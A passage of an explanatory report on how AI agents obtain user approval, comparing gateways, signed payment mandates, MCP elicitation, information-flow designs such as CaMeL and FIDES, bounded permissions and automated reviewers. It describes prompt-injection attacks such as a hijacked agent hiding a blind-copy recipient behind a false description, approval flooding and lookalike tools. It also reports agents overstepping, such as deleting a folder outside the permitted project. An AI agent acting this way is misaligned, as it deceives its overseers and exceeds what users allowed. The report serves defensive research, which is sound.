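The mediator stopped 90 per cent of the abuses, but in about two-thirds of those cases only because it couldn't determine what the command did. It prompted even more often for ordinary commands, so a user couldn't judge danger from the appearance of a prompt alone. The wording is more useful, because prompts that named a danger were over three times as common for abuses as for ordinary commands.

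The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how often a developer would see the warning. The catalogue gives commands from obscure programs the same weight as everyday commands, which are more likely to be on the mediator's list of trusted tools. It is also hard to estimate risk from the 10 per cent figure. Of the 133 abuses that passed silently, 112 were writes to temporary or project folders, or basic operations such as creating a folder. Some of those matter only if a later command uses the result. The other 21 exploited extra abilities of otherwise harmless tools.

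Both figures depend on the list of trusted tools. Every silent pass involved a listed tool, and 83.4 per cent of the ordinary commands were classed as uninspectable only because their tool was not listed. If a text-file viewer isn't on the list, for example, the user gets a prompt whenever the agent opens a file with it. Adding the viewer removes those prompts, but some viewers can also start other programs, and the mediator may then allow that too.

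After Weng extended the mediator to detect more risky file writes and more ways of reading credentials, silent passes fell from 15.0 to 10.0 per cent. Weng thinks that avoiding the trade-off would probably require monitoring what programs do when they run, in addition to analysing the command beforehand.

### An email with a blind copy

Agent Step-Up, a design by Kodathala and colleagues, mostly handles structured tool calls, which are easier to decode. An email tool, for example, has a field for each kind of recipient, so software can list the recipients without guessing what a command does. For a shell command with embedded code, the design can only add a warning.

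In their worked example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker controls the agent, which adds a blind copy to an outside address but describes the action as sending the report to the boss. The system then works as follows:

1. The agent sends the tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer. The gateway holds the credentials for sending mail, and the agent doesn't.
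2. The gateway converts the call into a fixed description that includes every argument and recipient, and stores it. The agent receives only a reference number.
3. The user opens a page from the gateway on their phone. Trusted code has written the approval card from the stored description. Its title names both recipients, and a note points out that there are two. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box marked untrusted.
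4. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a message that contains the digest of the description.
5. The agent repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email. If the agent has supplied a different version, the gateway refuses it.

Wang's keyed token also ties a permission to a call's arguments, but the agent could read the key in that prototype. In this prototype, the signing key is on the phone.

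The card puts quotation marks around values, makes invisible characters visible and keeps names the agent chose separate from its own labels. Its "allow similar" option is much narrower than a typical standing rule. The gateway may let only a capped amount and some free text of limited length vary. Recipients and accounts stay fixed, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses.

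### Tests without people

Nobody has tested Agent Step-Up with human users. Kodathala and colleagues wrote programs to stand in for users and gave the cards to language models, which some products already use as approvers.

One test used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked. A simulated approver compared the approval screen with the user's task. The attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the agent wrote the screen and 3 per cent when trusted code wrote it. The attacks that still succeeded with trusted code all used actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as opening a web page.

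This approver checks every detail of the trusted card, so Kodathala and colleagues treat its results as better than any person could achieve. The volunteers who tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger often approved harmful requests even when the screen showed the exact details. The trusted card also gave no benefit with a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, and the attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time with either card. Removing the explanation from the trusted card cut this to 5 per cent, which is a good reason to leave it out until someone has tested whether people can ignore it.

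A simpler card that shows only the payee and amount, as some payment systems do, also let more attacks through than the full card. When the simulated approver sometimes missed details and the agent described its actions honestly, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded with the simpler card and 6 per cent with the full one. The simpler card omits details such as an email's subject or an extra recipient.

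In the tests with language models, 15 models from nine companies each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30 per cent of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98 per cent when shown the trusted card. In the example with the blind copy, all 15 approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. The description didn't mention the blind copy, so even a perfect approver would have had no reason to refuse. The test does show that the models used the missing information once they had it.

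The approvers also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests when they saw the trusted card, and none when they saw the description. The rate with the card varied from zero to 39 per cent between models. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had put placeholder text where a real report would be, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the approver objected to it. Without those, the rate would be about 2 per cent. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 per cent if attacks were counted as missed whenever the refusal mentioned the placeholder. Real messages may well contain other harmless details that an approver would object to, so the rate of harmless requests refused in everyday use is probably higher than 2 per cent.

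### Floods, fatigue and a second device

Binding worked as expected in scripted tests. Attacks that changed or reused an action after approval always succeeded when one approval covered a whole session, and never succeeded against Agent Step-Up. Binding gives no protection if the user approves the wrong card, and an agent can keep asking until that happens.

The default settings allow one waiting card per session and six calls a minute, and they lock the requester out after three refusals. With these limits off, flooding always succeeded against a simulated user who sometimes missed details. With them on, it still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time. Simple arithmetic shows why limits don't help more. If a user wrongly approves a harmful request with probability p, and the attacker gets n separate chances, the attack succeeds with probability

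1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 20 per cent and three chances, that is 49 per cent. The simulated user's error rates were assumptions, and real people may be more or less careful.

Prompting less often didn't help much either. In a simulation where each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one, 35 per cent of attacks succeeded when the system prompted for every action, and 31 per cent when it prompted only for amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the second policy used actions that no longer triggered a prompt. With no prompts at all, 62 per cent succeeded. The ranking of the policies depends on how quickly fatigue builds up, and the researchers chose that rate themselves.

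The "allow similar" option had opposite effects on different simulated users. For the user who sometimes missed details, it cut recipient-switching attacks from 20 to 0 per cent. For one who sometimes approved without reading, it raised them from 30 to 70 per cent, because one unread approval also covered later uses.

The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because that version lacked the "allow similar" option. These results are weak evidence about whether a phone is worth having, because none of the tests let the attacker take over the computer's screen. Kodathala and colleagues still recommend a second device when an attacker could do that, or when someone may later need proof of the approval.

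### Signed mandates for payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. One mandate covers the purchase and another covers the payment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy some shoes. If the user is present, the shop signs a record of the items and price, and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate. The user sees the purchase there and signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate before releasing those details. The shop checks that the purchase mandate matches the record it signed by comparing their digests, which will differ if anyone has changed the shoes or the price.

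The user may also want the agent to buy the shoes later. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* gives the example of a purchase to be made once the price drops below $100. The user signs a set of limits on the trusted surface, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The limits name that key, so another agent can't use them. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves time for the task. The shop and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits.

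This is a standing rule with better controls. The user's signature covers any purchase within the limits, so the quality of the consent depends on how tight those limits are. The agent drafts the limits from its own understanding of the request, and the user has to notice if they are too loose. The specification also forbids the agent from presenting its mandates a second time unless the first attempt was rejected, but this rule is only reliable if someone other than the agent enforces it.

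In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, AP2 rejected every attempt to alter what the user had signed. However, the sample approval card identified payees less precisely than the signed data did. A spending limit across several payments works only if the developer keeps a running total.

According to AP2, verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw. This evidence is reliable only if the trusted surface displayed the purchase accurately. The specification requires the surface to run without a language model, but it allows one company to act as both the agent and the trusted surface.

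### Questions from a tool's server

The elicitation feature in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server request information from the user through the client. It can serve as an approval prompt, among other uses. In MCP's release post, the database company Supabase says it wants its tools to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data or the cost of a new project.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), from the current version of the standard (28 July 2026), describes two ways a server can ask the user for information. In form mode, the server sends a message and a list of fields, and the client turns them into a form. In URL mode, the client asks whether the user wants to visit a web page and shows the page's domain. The user then responds to the server on that page, and the answers don't pass through the client. Servers must use URL mode for passwords and payment credentials.

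The user can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window counts as cancelling. The client must also show which server sent the request. Form fields can have default values, which clients should fill in, so a yes-or-no question may appear with "yes" already selected, though the user can change it before sending.

Since July, a server may ask questions only while handling a request from the client. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that every question therefore traces back to something the user or their agent started. This prevents unprompted questions, but an agent steered by an attacker can still start the request.

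AP2 and MCP meet different conditions for a sound approval:

| Means of consent | Is the text trustworthy? | Can the agent answer for the user? | Does the answer cover one exact action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | Yes, if the trusted surface displays the purchase correctly | No, if the trusted surface works as specified | Yes |
| AP2, user absent | Yes for the limits, on the same condition | Not when the user sets the limits; the agent signs the purchase itself | No, it covers purchases within the limits |
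| MCP, form mode | Only if the server is honest | Depends on the client | No |
| MCP, URL mode | Only if the web page is honest | Depends on whether the agent can operate the browser | Only if the website arranges it |

Form mode helps against a misled agent if the server describes requests accurately. When the agent asks to delete a table, the database's server can write the question from the request it received, and the agent cannot change the wording. A deceptive or carelessly written server can show any text, as the audit of agent frameworks showed. The standard does not require the server to do only what the user accepted.

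"Accept" means even less in URL mode, where it records only that the user agreed to open the page. The client isn't told directly whether the user finished there, so it repeats the original request to find out. A payment page could show the exact amount and ask the user to sign for it, which would give much stronger consent than the form, but MCP leaves that to the website.

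## Prototype tests of narrower permissions and automated review

Someone still has to read a web page that shows the exact payment, and people tend to read less carefully the more often software asks for their approval. Several prototypes therefore try to ask less often. Some identify which actions a stranger's text could have influenced and let the others run without approval. ConLeash, a prototype from May 2026, lets users grant permissions that cover more than one action but less than a whole tool. Automated review uses a second model to check actions in place of the user.

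### Planning before reading

An assistant receives the user's request and a stranger's text in one stream, so it can mistake whose authority it is using, as Hardy's compiler did. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, treats the models as untrusted and uses ordinary software, rather than the models themselves, to keep the user's commands apart from content that might be malicious. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought CaMeL looked like an important advance.

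Suppose a user writes, "Send my tax file to my accountant. Her address is in the letter in my inbox." The letter came from outside, so the assistant can't trust what it contains. From TechSpot's description of the design, CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the request and writes a short program: fetch the letter, find the address in it, fetch the tax file, send the file to that address. This model never sees the letter.
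2. A second, quarantined model reads the letter and returns the address. If the letter also contains an instruction to send other files, this model has no tools to carry it out.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. The address came from the letter and the file from the user's drive.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks those origins against a policy. If a sensitive action depends on untrusted content, it can block the action or ask the user to confirm.

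The user authorized sending the file but not the address, which came from the letter. CaMeL can make that distinction, which Hardy's compiler couldn't. It doesn't need a model that reliably distinguishes instructions from data, because the model that plans never reads the data.

This doesn't ensure that the address is correct. If a stranger forged the letter, the file would still go to a thief even though the plan is exactly what the user wanted. The software can trace the address to the letter but can't identify whose it is. The only protection left is the check in step 4, which can either block an errand that may be legitimate or prompt the user.

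*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and lost comparatively few tasks. The simpler defences were removing tools the task doesn't need, marking outside text as untrusted, and repeating the user's instructions around it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was an exception.

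The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. If the user tells the assistant to read the accountant's message and send her whatever she asks for, the planning model can't write the program because it never receives her request.

### FIDES and the history of data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that relaxes this restriction. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its readers are the people who could read both:

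readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

FIDES checks tool calls against two kinds of rule. The first allows an action with consequences only if trusted data led to it. The second allows information to go only to people listed as its permitted readers. The second rule doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent, but it limits what information the attacker can extract.

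Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planning model by storing it in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading. Unlike in CaMeL, the model may read a variable, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and later actions with consequences fail the check. Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the planning model asks an isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker might be able to change the answer, but one word is too short to hold an instruction.

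In the tests with the checks on, the researchers judged that no real attack succeeded, compared with 152 successes against an ordinary agent without checks. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers dismissed them after looking at each one. Across the tests, some of the successes they dismissed were attempts the policy had blocked, and others were actions it permits, such as sending a Slack message with no link. The researchers also marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used, an advantage the labels wouldn't have in a real product.

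The table shows the share of harmless tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in every area except travel, but it still failed nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of these failures were intended. In a typical banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names, which a stronger model should do less often. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 per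 cent with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so FIDES would probably fail fewer tasks with a current one.

Labels also don't prevent the agent from making poor decisions. In one task, the user wanted the password changed if any bank transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. FIDES allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data.

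### Progent and the wording of the call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules about which tools the agent may use and with which inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It does not use the history of the data.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, so Progent needs new rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to forward it, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

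A language model writes these rules, so an attacker could try to fool it as well. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that the policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent can lose permissions without anyone's approval but needs approval to gain any. In the AgentDojo tests, 6 per cent of updates would have added permissions and so needed approval.

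Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on the ASB benchmark. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, the software accepted every request for wider permissions to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and removed the inappropriate ones, no attack succeeded.

Progent thus involves a smaller trade-off than FIDES, but its protection is also narrower. FIDES can stop an ordinary-looking call if untrusted text led to it, whereas Progent allows any call that matches its rules, whoever prompted it. Most of the attacks that got through on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Progent also doesn't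 stop attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules, which people can easily get wrong when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this only if whoever approves the wider permissions rejects the bad ones.

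### When the policy has to ask

All three systems can detect that the accountant's letter requires a decision, but only the user knows whether the email address is right. CaMeL would identify the address as coming from untrusted text. FIDES can require a trusted recipient, and this one isn't trusted. Progent would probably need a new rule allowing email to that address, which someone would have to approve. If the product asks the user, the protection again depends on what the prompt shows and whether the user reads it.

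In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) think researchers should count these approval requests. They report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. But they consider the usual comparison unfair, because it compares a protected agent working without human help with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would stop for approval before most actions that matter. They therefore counted how many approvals each design would need in the tasks it completed. Their own design, Prudentia, adds to FIDES a planning model that is given the rules and designed to avoid breaking them. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini.

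| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ask only when the label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asking when the check fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The WASP tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

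Prudentia saves some prompts by letting the user vouch for an email once instead of approving each job in it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the agent then treats the email as trusted and does all ten, which saves nine prompts. As with a standing rule, the approval can also cover something the user didn't intend, such as an eleventh job that an attacker added and the user overlooked.

No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo comparison either, but this was partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would review each request and stop any that came from an attacker. Real users may be much less reliable, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work, but suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker can't alter. Halving the number of prompts may well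 help people concentrate, but none of these prototype tests included human users, so they didn't measure this effect.

### ConLeash, between "once" and "always"

A user can also reduce prompts by granting a wider permission, though "always allow" usually grants far more access than the current action needs. Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash to offer an option between approving each prompt and always allowing (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026).

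In one ConLeash example, a user asks an assistant to answer a customer's question about a product, and the assistant tries to search the project's sales folder for prices. If the user clicks "always allow" in an ordinary client, the search tool can later search the whole home folder without another prompt. ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as the current file or everything in the sales folder. If the user picks the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the home folder triggers a new one. For an email, the choices cover both the files the assistant may attach and the people it may send them to.

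ConLeash describes every call by four features: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does to it. A call runs without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier permission on all four. Permission to read a folder therefore doesn't cover deleting it. Users can also write fixed rules in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to outsiders. ConLeash keeps track of sensitive data, so compressing a file before emailing it doesn't bypass that rule.

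ConLeash compares permissions exactly, in about 8 milliseconds. But a language model has to work out the four features first, which takes 4.69 seconds per call unless the software has done it in advance. If the model misjudges a call, ConLeash still applies the correct rule, but to an inaccurate description of the call.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and marked 291 calls that went beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of them, or 95.5 per cent, while a tool-wide "always allow" detected none. The researchers marked the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the test shows that the software applies that definition well, but not that the developers would have objected to those calls.

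They also ran a study with 16 people, who each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a bounded standing permission in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, and a tool-wide one in 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts. Under ConLeash, 41.9 per cent of tool calls needed no new prompt because earlier permissions covered them. In three further tasks, participants wrote their own fixed rules, and ConLeash enforced 45 of 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce.

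Fifteen of the 16 participants showed the same preference for bounded permissions, so the direction of the result is probably not due to chance. The size of the difference is much less certain because the sample was so small, and nine of the participants used AI agents every day. The main results measure which kind of permission people chose, not how often they refused something harmful. Bounded permissions don't protect users who pick the widest option each time, or who approve the new prompt as readily as the people in Yan's study approved what their own rules sent back to them.

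Before the study, 13 participants said they use "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, yet in the study they rarely chose it when it covered a whole tool. This suggests that they weren't behaving as they do at home, perhaps because being watched by researchers made them more careful. If so, people at home might give tool-wide permissions much more often than the participants did, which would leave ConLeash more room to help. But they might also choose wider boundaries.

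### How well automated reviewers do

Automated review removes most approval prompts. In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having a person also check those commands would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

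Anthropic published three tests of an automated reviewer in March 2026. Two used actions that agents had really attempted, so their results are harder to dismiss as artificial. In one of these, the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In the other, it blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The third test used 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, and the reviewer missed 5.7 per cent of them. Anthropic described switching to auto mode as a big improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully checks every action.

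The 17 per cent and the 89 per cent come from different sets of actions, so they don't measure how much the reviewer improved between March and August. The 52 cases were overeager attempts to help, and many looked like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. The commands in the later comparison were meant to be clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to recognise.

Outside organisations have also tested the reviewer, though Anthropic arranged and published two of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. The new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed among those Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

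Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where a reviewer checks their actions. This result mostly reflects the models' own resistance, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded when nothing checked their actions. Tests of OpenAI's Codex give better evidence that review helps. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83 per cent when an automated reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has updated that reviewer since the test.

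Li and colleagues ran their 50 developer sessions through auto mode, which stopped six of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, or 2.1 per cent. In one session, the user had permitted work in one project, but the agent deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues say that auto mode isn't built to catch such cases, because it judges whether an action is dangerous in itself, not whether it exceeds an earlier permission. The low figure is therefore a poor measure of how well auto mode does its intended job, but it shows that a product can block most dangerous commands and still let an agent go well beyond what its user agreed to.

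### Protection or permission

The case for automated review is that a model, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or rush. If users approve nearly everything, replacing them with a model that blocks most dangerous commands should prevent a lot of harm. Users would arguably give up little by way of consent, because approving a prompt without reading it is barely consent.

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 21 agent products, reject this conclusion. They argue that a reviewer has to infer what the user wants, which the user could state directly. A rule that lets an agent read one project folder leaves nothing to interpret. A model deciding whether reading a system file is "relevant" to fixing a bug must guess at things the user never mentioned, such as how much risk they accept, and a better model would still have to guess. An attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead the reviewer.

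Anthropic's own results give this argument some support. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorised the action.

Wang and colleagues are less convincing when they treat industry practice as proof. In April 2026, they found that all 21 products kept people involved in security decisions, and they called this a natural experiment in favour of human control. Four months later, Anthropic made automated review the default on several plans. Decisions still go to the user after repeated blocks, so people remain involved, but industry practice no longer supports human control so clearly. Companies may also have kept approval prompts because they are easy to build or because a click shifts responsibility to the user, neither of which shows that prompts work.

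The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues accept that constant approval turns users into "OK-button machines" and that a model can usefully filter out clearly safe or clearly dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They disagree mainly about actions that fit the request but that the user never mentioned, such as deleting old copies while tidying a folder. A reviewer that allows the deletion may correctly predict that the user would approve, but the user hasn't approved it. Asking the user would resolve this only if they thought before answering.

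Fourteen of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes work. When the researchers described a case where auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask, all 16 said they would trust ConLeash. This is weak evidence because the question came from the team that built ConLeash, which includes all three people who wrote the position paper by Wang and colleagues. Most of the same participants had also admitted to clicking prompts away.

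### What 21 proposals leave out

A system could escape this choice if it required little effort from users, stated its rules precisely and enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. In a review covering work up to early June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals for permissions that individual users can set and concluded that none fully combined all three. Twelve kept the effort for users low, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven had a formal basis for their rules, such as security labels. Twelve enforced the rules in a way that always gives the same answer for the same action.

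Their lists don't quite support this, because one system, FORGE, appears in all three. They may have judged that it falls short in some respect, but they don't explain how. They consider Prudentia one of the closest candidates but fault it for the number of questions it asks users. ConLeash, which isn't among the 21, also comes close, though it relies on a language model to describe each call before it can apply its rules. CaMeL and FIDES fall outside the review because their developers set the policy once for everyone, so the accountant's client would have no say in whether an address from a letter is good enough.

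None of the 21 proposals comes with a proof that the software enforcing the rules does so correctly. Michael and Roesner think such a proof is worth attempting, since this software is a small part of any agent and the rest relies on it.

Most of the prototypes give users no clear way to take back a permission they later regret. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw one, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial products usually do better, with exceptions such as Claude Cowork's folder access, but they tend to offer a choice between frequent prompts and a reviewer whose decisions users can barely see or adjust.
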